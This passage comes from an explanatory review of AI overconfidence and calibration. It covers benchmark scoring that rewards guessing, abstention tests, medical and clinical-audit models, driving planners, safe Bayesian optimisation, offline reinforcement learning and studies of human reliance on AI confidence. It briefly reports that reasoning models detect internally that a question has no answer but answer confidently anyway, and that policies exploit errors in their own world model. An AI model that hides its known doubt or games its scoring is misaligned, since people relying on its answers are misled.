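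The two proposals lead to similar behaviour. A chatbot has to choose between asking the user, looking something up, passing the question on and answering with a caveat, but a single confidence figure does not show which would help. For example, a stronger model would be no better at guessing the dog's weight, so passing the question on to one would not help.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues, who work mostly at OpenAI, trace confident errors to two stages of development. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen a birthday often enough can only produce a plausible date. Under simplified assumptions, the researchers prove that the rate of false answers about such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays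 appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the tests that developers use to compare models discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit.

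Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. If p is the chance that an answer is right and L is the penalty:

expected score of answering = p − (1 − p) × L

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make abstaining pay below a chosen confidence t, the examiner sets:

L = t / (1 − t)

| Confidence needed to answer (t) | Penalty (L) | Expected score if 60% likely to be right | Expected score if 95% likely to be right |
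|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 99 | −39.00 | −4.00 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

This is Chow's rule applied to an exam. Compared with a right answer, a wrong answer loses 1 + L points and abstaining loses 1. The last row therefore has the same penalties as the earlier example, 100 for a missed danger and 1 for a review.

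A penalty for wrong answers works only if the model's confidence is about right. Suppose a model is 95% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, its confidence implies an average gain of 0.50 points per answer, so it answers and loses an average of 3 points each time. With a correct confidence of 60%, it would have abstained and scored 0.

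Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions from SimpleQA and instructions that gave the scoring rule. All four models abstained more when the penalty for errors was higher, but with penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. Scores below zero mean that fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right with a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% with a penalty of 9.

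This result suggests that changing the scoring is not enough by itself. The models were given the scoring rule and still answered too often, so their confidence was wrong as well as their incentives. Incentives could still explain how the models became overconfident, if developers selected them for accuracy on tests that reward guessing.

The researchers also tried a simple fix: the model answers twice and abstains if the answers are inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the fix improved every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, abstaining cannot raise the score, so the model instead used its second answer to choose the better of the two.

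### Whether models decline to answer

Unlike SimpleQA, some tests use questions that nobody could answer as asked. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 such questions, including questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. They made some by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems and leaving only the final question. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

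The 20 models, which included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, almost always abstained correctly on one set of questions with unknown answers. On MediQ, a set of medical questions with incomplete patient details, they almost never abstained when they should have. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it, and often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but don't report this in their answers.

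Kirichenko and colleagues also tested one model after successive stages of training. The stage that rewarded it for answers a program could verify as correct made it worse at abstaining, as expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument.

Later results on SimpleQA show that reasoning models do not have to behave this way. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of its answers wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, abstained often and made far fewer errors, though its accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, was slightly lower.

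Questions with missing details were still a problem in 2026, at least for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Sadi and colleagues gave five of these models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and one that didn't say who or what it was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

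| | Complete question | Detail missing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Request for clarification, or refusal | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Error rate among answers given | 39.1% | 52.0% |

When a question was missing a detail, the models asked for it about a third of the time. Otherwise they mostly answered as if nothing were missing, and only 27 of their 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the gap or stated an assumption. Three quarters of all wrong answers had no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The models hedged wrong answers about as often when the question was incomplete (27.3%) as when it was complete (22.3%), and the difference could be due to chance. Hedging barely distinguished wrong answers from right ones, with an AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

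These figures may understate what the models can do. Sadi and colleagues used the lowest reasoning settings and told the models to be concise, which may discourage caveats. Some of the shortened questions still pointed to the right answer.

The study also shows how easily a test can penalise caution. The two scorers first marked nearly all the requests for clarification as wrong answers, and a few as right ones. They agreed with each other, so the usual check on scoring did not reveal the problem. The researchers found it in a later audit and relabelled 247 responses as abstentions.

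Developers can train a model to give better confidence estimates when it only has to choose from a list. Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026), in *GLiDE*, trained a model to assign a probability to each option without writing out any reasoning. They trained it partly on the probabilities that a reasoning model gave after working through the questions, so that it would learn how much doubt remained. Knowledge questions included "I don't know" as an option, and the training favoured that option where the model's own confidence had been low. On hidden test questions from an outside leaderboard, the model's ECE was 2.0%, compared with 4.1% to 8.0% for five competitors. However, ECE is a poor guide to decisions at a particular threshold, and the method does not apply to free text.

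### Breast tissue with most of the image removed

Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*, tested how a model's stated confidence changes when the model loses the information it needs. They used 58 microscope images of breast tissue, 26 malignant and 32 benign. Each image came with a mask, a black-and-white picture that marks some of the cell nuclei and leaves out colour, texture and the surrounding tissue.

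Six general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, classified every case five times under each of three conditions, which gave 5,220 responses. Each time, the model had to answer "malignant" or "benign" and give a confidence from 0 to 100.

| Input | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 69.4% | 79.8 | 5.6 |
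| Mask only | 49.6% | 67.6 | −0.8 |
| Image and mask | 68.0% | 79.5 | 5.0 |

Given only the mask, the models were less accurate than always answering "benign", which would be right 55.2% of the time. Their average confidence was still 67.6, and it was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Deferring the least confident cases would therefore probably have improved accuracy on the rest very little.

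Güler and colleagues conclude that the models maintain their confidence independently of accuracy. This slightly overstates the result, because confidence fell by 12 points on average when accuracy fell by 20, widening the gap between them from about 10 points to 18. These averages cover very different models. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 99.3% accuracy on the images to 50.3% on the masks, while Grok 4.2 was close to 47% on both. The models' average confidence on the masks ranged from about 55, which is nearly right for guessing with 50% accuracy, to about 81.

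Declining to answer may have been the best response to many of the masks, but the format did not allow it. The study therefore shows that the models' confidence was too high, and leaves open whether they would have answered if they could have declined. A score of 67.6 out of 100 is also not necessarily a probability. The dataset has been public since 2008, so some models may have been trained on the images, which would inflate their measured accuracy on the full images.

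### Passing answers to a stronger model

A language model's confidence can be right on average but wrong for particular groups. Recalibration cannot remove this error, known as grouping loss. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) found in *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* that two families of models were more overconfident about people of some nationalities than others.

Melo and colleagues measured grouping loss in 27 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks came from US census data, such as predicting from a description of a person whether their income is high. Part of the uncertainty in these tasks is aleatoric. The grouping loss was substantial, but smaller in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. Greater size therefore seems to reduce this part of the error, although it made little difference to abstention in the 2025 tests.

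Their method also estimates which individual answers are worth passing on:

1. Recalibrate the model's probabilities on a small part of the labelled data.
2. On another part, fit a decision tree that divides people into groups by how far the outcomes differ from the recalibrated probabilities.
3. For a new case, add its group's average difference to the recalibrated probability.
4. If this correction moves the probability across the decision threshold, estimate the excess decision cost from its distance to the threshold.

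Suppose a model gives a woman with a graduate degree and long experience a 45% chance of a high income, and the tree shows that such women have high incomes 20 percentage points more often than the model predicts. The corrected probability is 65%. If both kinds of error cost 1 and the threshold is 50%, the model's answer of "no" has an expected cost of 0.65, compared with 0.35 for "yes". The excess decision cost is 0.30, so this case would be among the first sent to a stronger model.

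On the income task, Melo and colleagues used this rule to pass cases between Llama 3 models of different sizes. The combination was about 4% more accurate than the 70-billion-parameter model alone, at roughly 30% of its cost. Deferring whenever a model stated low confidence did not work because the models' stated confidence was too unreliable.

Some of the gain may come from the labelled outcomes used to fit the tree, which the large model did not have when it worked alone. A hospital would need similar records. The income task also has only two possible answers. Equal costs would be unrealistic in most medical uses, although the method accepts unequal ones. Bouchard, in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, notes that engineers still mostly set the thresholds for such systems by trial and error, and derives the trade-off between cost and quality mathematically.

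### Agents that work through long tasks

An **agent** is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as search or a database. Small errors in confidence can matter more for agents because they accumulate across steps. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of being right and nothing corrects a mistake, the agent finishes without an error 67% of the time. If the chance is actually 95% per step, that falls to 36%.

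In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agents on 750 audits of patient records. One kind of audit asked whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent had to find the time of the scan and the relevant blood tests, apply the clinical definition and cite its evidence. It could answer yes, no, or one of two forms of "indeterminate", and had to state its confidence. A fifth of the cases were indeterminate.

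The researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each agent and the other half to test it. Audits below the threshold would go to a clinician. The table shows results for five of the agents on the first half.

| Model | Accuracy on all cases | AUC of stated confidence | Accuracy on the most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 79.2% |
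| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 83.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 74.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 79.8% |

Across all 16 agents, accuracy did not predict how well an agent's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones (correlation −0.12). Even the best agents were wrong on about one in six of their most confident answers. The Gemini models stated 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases, so no confidence threshold could divide those cases.

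The difference in confidence affected how many cases clinicians had to check. To meet a target of 76% correct audits overall, they had to check 29.6% of cases with Sonnet 5 and 39.2% with GPT-5.4, although the two models were almost equally accurate alone. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, they had to check every case. Based on the published totals, about 16% of the audits that Sonnet 5 completed without review would have been wrong, compared with about 22% for GPT-5.4.

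No clinician took part in the test. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would be right on 90% of deferred cases, but those cases may well be harder than average. Each agent also had a limited number of usable thresholds, so part of the difference between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 reflects where those thresholds happened to fall. The 76% target is low for clinical work, and at a target of 85%, more than 90% of each agent's cases needed review.

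The agents stated their confidence only after finishing an audit, so the results do not show whether they would stop halfway when a record was missing or ask which definition to apply. Chatrath and colleagues describe how to evaluate help given during a task, but this requires rerunning the agent under each policy, because an answer at one step changes every later step. In an audit of old records, a late hand-over mainly wastes computing time, but an agent that orders a drug or changes a record may already have done harm by the time it reports low confidence.

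## Simulated driving and control: acting on an overconfident model

A car that steers badly changes what its cameras see next, so one error can lead to another, whereas a classifier that misreads one scan still gets the same next one. A planner also compares many possible actions, and if it looks for the best predicted result, it tends to choose actions whose results its model overestimates.

### Errors that build up

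Suppose a driving model has learned from recordings of people who stay near the middle of their lane. The car drifts 0.1 m to one side, which rarely happens in the recordings, and the model's steering makes the drift 10% larger every half second. After ten seconds, the car is about 0.67 m off centre. If the model had learned to reduce the drift by 10% every half second, the car would be about 1 cm off centre.

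A test on recorded data would miss this difference, because it puts the car back on the recorded path before each prediction. It would also make the model's uncertainty estimates look better than they are. For example, conformal margins fitted to recorded positions could be too narrow once the car's own steering had taken it away from those positions.

Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, trained a driving model to recover from its own errors. The model plans a path for the next six seconds, and the car follows only the start of it before the model plans again. During training, a simulator moved the car along the planned path for two seconds at a time, and the model then had to steer back towards the human driver's path. Compared with training on recordings alone, this reduced the collision rate by up to 27.0% on one dataset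 and up to 79.5% at dense intersections in another. In the tests, the car always followed the path with the highest confidence, so the results show the benefit of learning to recover but not whether the model's confidence was right.

### The best-looking option

Suppose a planner compares ten equally good actions, and its estimate of each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest will be about 1.5 too high. With 100 actions, it will be about 2.5 too high, so the more actions the planner compares, the more it overestimates the one it chooses.

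This does no harm while the actions are equally good. But suppose there is also an eleventh action, which is better than the others by 1 and whose value the planner estimates without error. The planner will still choose one of the ten worse actions 82% of the time, because at least one of them usually looks better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a slightly wrong model can become dangerously wrong in this way when a policy (a rule for choosing actions) is optimised against it.

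A common remedy is to subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from each estimate and compare the resulting lower bounds. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a planner comparing plain estimates can be misled by the largest error among all the options, while one comparing lower bounds is affected only by its uncertainty about the best option. The table shows the effect in the example with eleven actions.

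| What the planner compares | Chance of choosing a worse action |
|---|---|
| Estimates alone | 82% |
| Estimates minus 2 standard deviations, with the correct value of 1 | 1.3% |
| Estimates minus 2 standard deviations, with an overconfident value of 0.5 | 21% |

Subtracting four standard deviations instead of two would correct this, but only if the planner understates every uncertainty by the same factor.

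### A safety margin

Overconfidence also makes a planner leave too little room for error. Suppose a self-driving car has to pass a parked van, and its planner allows a 1% chance of contact. The planner models its error about the van's position as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, so it keeps a margin of 2.33 × 0.5 = 1.16 m. If the standard deviation is really 1.0 m, the chance of contact is about 12%.

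| Allowed chance of contact | Margin the planner keeps | Real chance of contact | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 m | 26% | 2.6 |
| 1% | 1.16 m | 12% | 12 |
| 0.01% | 1.86 m | 3.1% | about 310 |

A stricter limit makes the car safer but the planner's safety estimate much less accurate. The tails of a bell curve fall off so quickly that halving the standard deviation shrinks the smallest tail probabilities by the largest factor.

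With the correct standard deviation, the planner would need a margin of 2.33 m to meet the 1% limit. On a narrow street, the car might have to wait, or slow down and measure the van's position again. Correcting the overconfidence would make the car safer but slower, and too large a standard deviation could leave it stuck behind the van.

### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Engineers often tune a machine by running trials on the machine itself. Suppose each trial of a robot's controller gives a performance score, and a score below a limit means the robot may fall. Safe Bayesian optimisation looks for the best settings without trying any that would score below the limit.

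The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from settings that the engineer knows to be safe. It fits a Gaussian process to the scores so far, which gives every setting a predicted score and a standard deviation. From these it calculates a lower bound:

lower bound = predicted score − β × standard deviation

The algorithm considers a new setting safe if the lower bound at a setting already considered safe, minus the largest possible drop between the two, is above the limit. It then tries the most uncertain of the useful safe settings and repeats.

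The multiplier β determines how cautious the algorithm is. In the theory, β is the sum of a term for measurement noise and B, an upper bound on the norm of the unknown function. The norm measures how large and rapid the function's ups and downs are. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) argue that engineers have no practical way to calculate such a bound. They found that implementations instead used shortcuts, such as setting β to 2, 3 or 4, which removes the safety guarantee.

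They tested the consequences on 100 artificial functions, each with a norm of 10. Each version of the algorithm ran 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run. The versions with a stated B were meant to stay safe in at least 99% of runs. In the last column, 0% is the safety limit and 100% is the best possible score.

| Version | Runs that broke the limit, average | Runs that broke the limit, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
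|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

The guarantee is supposed to hold for every function, but with B = 2.5 the algorithm broke the limit in more than 13% of runs on the worst one, even though the average of 0.86% seems to meet the 99% target. An engineer has only one robot to tune and cannot tell in advance whether it resembles the average function or the worst one.

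The correct bound prevented violations, but in 30% of runs the algorithm never got beyond its starting settings. An engineer who sees this has a reason to try a smaller B, but the data would not show when B had become too small.

LoSBO, Fiedler and colleagues' alternative, still uses the Gaussian process to choose promising settings, but uses a limit on how steeply the score can change to determine which settings are safe. Suppose the score must stay at or above 5, a trial scored 8, the measurement error is at most 0.5, and the score changes by at most 2 per unit of the setting. Then every setting within (8 − 0.5 − 5) / 2 = 1.25 units of the one tried is safe, however wrong the Gaussian process is.

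If the engineer does not know the steepest slope either, this only replaces one uncertain assumption with another. If the score could really change by 4 per unit, a setting 1.25 units away might score as low as 2.5. In the experiments, the researchers calculated the slope from the true function and added 10%, so they did not test LoSBO with a wrong assumption. Still, a slope is easier to relate to what an engineer knows about a machine. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, notes that finding a valid limit is still not trivial and cites safety violations caused by wrong settings of the Gaussian process.

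*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice while that safety depends on a numerical bound on the norm. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues try to estimate the bound from the trials. Their algorithm generates many random functions that fit the scores so far, calculates their norms, and uses one of the largest as the bound. They report better performance and safety than existing methods in simulations and on a real inverted pendulum. But their proof assumes that the norm of the real function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. If the real function is more irregular than any of them, the bound can still be too low.

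*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a different method, which becomes more cautious whenever its violations exceed a rate chosen by the user. At a rate of 5%, it could break the safety limit once in 20 trials. This may be acceptable for a robot that falls on a mat, but not for a medical device if one bad setting could injure the patient.

### Driving with ensembles and sampled futures

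Researchers have used disagreement among an ensemble of models to make self-driving cars more cautious in unfamiliar scenes. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), Filos, Tigkas and colleagues trained several models on expert driving and used each one to rate how well a plan matched what an expert would do. The car could then follow the plan whose lowest rating was highest. Suppose three models rate one plan 9, 8 and 1, and another 6, 6 and 5. The first plan has the higher average, but the car would choose the second because its lowest rating is 5 rather than 1.

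In simulation, using several models together reduced some of the serious errors that a single model made in unfamiliar scenes. A variant asked an expert driver for help when the uncertainty was too high. Neither version helps with an error that all the models share.

*Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model to generate many possible futures for the surrounding traffic. The planner limits the average danger in the worst of these futures, instead of planning for the most likely one. In tests on two datasets, the paper reports safer, more efficient and more comfortable driving than with earlier methods. The method also represents the road in a new way, so it is unclear from the overall improvement how much the treatment of uncertainty contributed.

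A planner of this kind can prepare only for futures the model generates. If a pedestrian has a 1% chance of stepping into the road, 20 sampled futures will all miss it 82% of the time, even if the model's probability is correct. If the model puts the chance at 0.1%, they will all miss it 98% of the time. When they do, even the worst sampled future will not include this danger.

### When better predictions do not help

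An accurate prediction or a correct uncertainty estimate helps only if the planner uses it. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving driving planners the actual future movements of other road users. They tested the planners in 1,118 common traffic scenes and 80 difficult ones, which involved tasks such as avoiding parked vehicles or changing lanes in dense traffic. Planners received a score from 0 to 100 that combines collisions, progress, comfort and other measures.

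| Planner | Common scenes: usual predictions | Perfect | None | Difficult scenes: usual predictions | Perfect | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 93.80 | 41.07 | 41.88 | not tested | 30.63 |
| DTPP | 64.54 | 53.65 | 51.09 | 37.27 | 25.12 | 21.72 |
| GameFormer | 34.99 | 33.92 | 30.24 | 4.10 | 3.28 | 3.28 |
| GameFormer + DIPP | 79.83 | 81.04 | 58.14 | 21.26 | 19.00 | 13.19 |
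| DIPP | 73.35 | 74.19 | 49.58 | 21.25 | 12.90 | 13.07 |

The planner PDM-Closed assumes that all other road users will continue at the same speed. In common scenes, this assumption achieved 98% of the improvement that perfect predictions gave over using no predictions. Having predictions was important in these scenes, but making them more accurate added little.

Perfect predictions lowered DTPP's score in both sets of scenes, possibly because DTPP had learned to rate plans using its own imperfect predictions and the perfect ones were unfamiliar input. In the difficult scenes, however, perfect predictions significantly reduced DTPP's collisions, even though its total score fell by 12 points.

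The range of manoeuvres mattered more in difficult scenes. PDM-Closed considers 15 plans, all of which follow the current lane. Increasing this to 60 similar plans raised its score only from 41.88 to 42.96. When Distelzweig and colleagues added plans that used neighbouring lanes, the score with 60 plans rose to 63.66. In common scenes, the score fell slightly, from 92.84 to 91.49.

These results suggest that better uncertainty estimates could help such planners only to a limited extent. If changing lanes is the only way past an obstacle, a planner that never considers it will fail however confident it is. But the benchmark varied the accuracy of the predictions, not their calibration, so it does not show what happens when a planner relies on a wrong estimate of its own error.

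In *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that uncertainty deserves attention only if resolving it would improve the car's plan. Their system, SIGMA, can query a large cloud-based model about objects the car does not recognise. Before sending a query, it simulates several possible versions of the scene and estimates how much a clear answer would improve the plan.

For example, suppose the car detects an object in its lane that is either an empty bag (90%) or a rock (10%). Swerving has a penalty of 3, and driving over a rock has a penalty of 100. Without more information, the car should swerve. If it could identify the object first, it would swerve only for a rock, and the average penalty would fall from 3 to 0.3. Identifying the object is therefore worth 2.7. If the object were two lanes away, the car would drive straight on in either case, so identifying it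 would be worth nothing.

In CARLA, a driving simulator, SIGMA made 50% fewer unnecessary requests than a system that made requests at fixed intervals. It also completed more routes and was up to 26.2% faster in scenes with moving obstacles. The fixed-interval system is a weak comparison because it ignores uncertainty.

A car can ignore much of its uncertainty, but the calculation still needs correct probabilities. If an overconfident detector puts the chance of a rock at 0.1%, driving straight on appears to have an expected loss of only 0.1, and getting an answer about the rock appears to be worth less than that. The car will neither ask nor swerve, so its real expected loss is 10 instead of 3.

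### Offline reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy by trying actions and receiving rewards. **Offline reinforcement learning** uses only existing records, which makes it attractive when trial and error would be dangerous, as in medicine. But the system cannot try an action and discover that it is worse than it looks.

One family of methods first learns a model of how the world responds to actions, usually an ensemble. The policy then practises in this model, with a penalty for uncertainty:

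adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

The weight λ determines how strongly the policy avoids uncertain actions. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses ensemble disagreement to discourage such actions in real robots. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) instead uses the model only where epistemic uncertainty is below a threshold. Its reasoning assumes the model is flexible enough to represent the real world, unlike straight lines fitted to a curve.

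*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) examined whether penalties track the model's real errors. The researchers trained policies in the learned model without any penalty and picked the five whose predicted rewards most exceeded the real ones. They replayed those policies' actions in the full physics simulator and compared each predicted movement with the correct one.

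Uncertainty estimates can become less informative when a policy exploits the model's errors. For a simulated running robot, the rank correlation between the ensemble's standard deviation and the real error was 0.82 on records from other policies, but fell to 0.61 on the actions of the five policies that had exploited the model. This did not happen for a hopping robot, where the correlation stayed at 0.79.

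Lu and colleagues then tuned the penalty separately for each of 12 datasets. The average score rose to 65.2, from 34.2 with an earlier method called MOPO. The tuning also changed λ, the number of models, and the length of the simulated runs used to train the policy, so the higher score doesn't by itself show that better uncertainty estimates produce better policies. The average gain was 47 points on the three datasets where the tuning kept MOPO's own penalty formula, and 26 on the nine where it chose a different one. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the other settings.

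The size of the penalty also mattered, apart from how it ranked actions. The ensemble's variance is the square of its standard deviation, so the two rank all actions identically. Yet using the variance as the penalty never worked well for the hopping robot and gave large gains for the running robot.

*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) tested calibration more directly. Its method divides the ensemble's disagreement by a typical prediction error on held-out records, then makes the policy more cautious where the result is high. It averaged 85.2 over nine tasks, compared with 81.6 for the method it builds on and 92.9 for a method with a much larger ensemble. Without the calibration step, the score on one task fell from 59.3 to 16.1, but this comparison used a single run. The complete method averaged 101.6 on the same task in the main results, and the difference between that score and 59.3 is about as large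 as the apparent effect of calibration.

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, question whether these penalties work for the reason their designers give. They replaced the learned model with the simulator's true physics, which eliminated model error and reduced the uncertainty penalty to zero. The policies failed completely on most tasks, when they should have improved.

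Sims and colleagues trace the failure to these methods' short practice runs. Suppose each run starts from a recorded situation and lasts only five steps. The situation at the fifth step is valued by an estimate of future rewards, and if no run ever continues from there, nothing corrects that estimate. The policy then favours final situations whose values are overestimated, and the overestimates spread to earlier steps. In one test, model errors could have explained the estimated values only if the predicted rewards had been around 100 million, but they stayed below 10.

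This is still a case of choosing overestimated options, but the error is in the estimate of future rewards, not in the model of the world. A penalty on model uncertainty can prevent it by accident, by steering the policy away from such situations, so the higher scores of penalised methods do not prove that the penalties corrected an overconfident model.

### What the simulations leave out

Many driving simulators replay recorded traffic, so other cars do not brake or move aside for the simulated one. Yadav and Meisen point out that a planner can exploit this by waiting for a gap that the recording guarantees. Replay can also penalize a planner unfairly, because a replayed car may hit the simulated one where a real driver would have stopped. Yadav and Meisen trained with reactive traffic but tested with replayed traffic, so that how well the other drivers were simulated would not affect the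 results.

In the reactive version of the benchmark that Distelzweig and colleagues used, other cars adjust their speed according to a simple rule, while pedestrians still follow their recorded paths. The planners receive the positions of other road users directly instead of detecting them in camera images. The tests therefore cannot show what happens when a detector is wrongly confident that the road is empty. They also did not include a person who could take over, which can matter in a real crash.

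The 1,118 common scenes are also too few to rule out rare collisions. A planner that had no collisions in any of them could still have a collision rate of up to about 0.27% per scene, at 95% confidence. That would be far too high for a car that meets many such scenes every day.

The robot tasks used in offline reinforcement learning are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Lu and colleagues note that research on these methods had used only such environments. Any noise a model estimates in them must come from its own errors. This may be why MOPO's penalty, which is based on estimated aleatoric uncertainty, worked. With patients or traffic, the same penalty would also steer the policy away from actions whose results naturally vary, even when the model estimates the probabilities of those results accurately.

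## Experiments with people who see the model's confidence

In the simulations above, the system acted on its own confidence. In medicine, a person often makes the final decision after seeing a model's answer and confidence, so the harm from a confidence figure that is too high depends on what that person does with it.

Most of these experiments have a similar design. Participants answer a question alone, see an AI's answer with a confidence figure, and then give a final answer. To test the effect of miscalibration, researchers make the figure accurate for one group and too high or too low for others. They keep the AI's accuracy the same across groups to separate the effect of wrong confidence from that of poor predictions. They measure reliance (how often people adopt the AI's answer), the accuracy of the final answers, and sometimes whether people notice that the confidence is wrong.

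### Accurate confidence without better decisions

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to judge from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Half the workers saw the model's confidence, which was well calibrated. Each worker judged 40 cases, spread evenly over confidence levels from 50% to 100%, and gained 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

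Workers who saw the model's confidence switched to its answer more often when that confidence was above 80%. Workers who didn't see it relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. But showing the confidence did not make the final answers more accurate.

The workers alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every confidence level. Someone who overruled the model when it was uncertain therefore usually replaced its answer with one less likely to be right. When the model was confident, the workers mostly agreed with it already. As with the imperfect reviewers discussed under Chow's rule, knowing that a model is unsure helps only if the person can do better. The experiment could also have missed a small improvement, since each group had only 36 people.

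### When the displayed confidence is wrong

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) directly tested the effects of wrong confidence in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. In two experiments with 126 people each, participants identified photos as New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People were right about 65% of the time without help. The AI was right 70% of the time, and its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

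In the first experiment, participants practised on ten photos without learning the right answers. In the second, the researchers told them whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave feedback during practice. Everyone then judged 30 photos without feedback.

| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted, no warning | Gain in accuracy, no warning | Advice adopted, with warning and feedback | Gain in accuracy, with warning and feedback |
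|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points | 44.9% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57.0% | 11.9 points | 58.8% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points | 46.1% | 8.0 points |

When people got no warning, overstating the AI's confidence by ten points removed about 40% of the benefit of its advice, a loss of about 0.6 standard deviations. People accepted more wrong advice. Understating the confidence did about as much damage, because people rejected more right advice. Only 26% of people advised by the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident.

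The warning and feedback raised this to 74%, but hardly improved the final answers. People adopted too little of the advice and trusted the AI's answers less, although its accuracy had not changed. The wording may have contributed, because it gave the example of an AI with 90% stated confidence and 70% accuracy, a gap twice the real one. But exaggeration cannot be the whole explanation, because people who learned that their AI was more accurate than its confidence suggested did not adopt significantly more of its advice.

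*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) tested people on a breast cancer diagnosis task with an AI that was about 80% accurate. Displaying low confidence made people trust the AI less, agree with it less and take longer. Displaying high confidence slightly lowered their diagnostic performance. The paper suggests that they relied on the AI too much, but high confidence did not significantly increase agreement with it, so the cause is uncertain.

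Seeing a model's confidence can also change how sure people are of themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's own confidence moves towards the AI's. If someone is right 60% of the time but feels 70% sure, an AI that shows 80% will make that person more overconfident, while one that shows 65% will make them less so.

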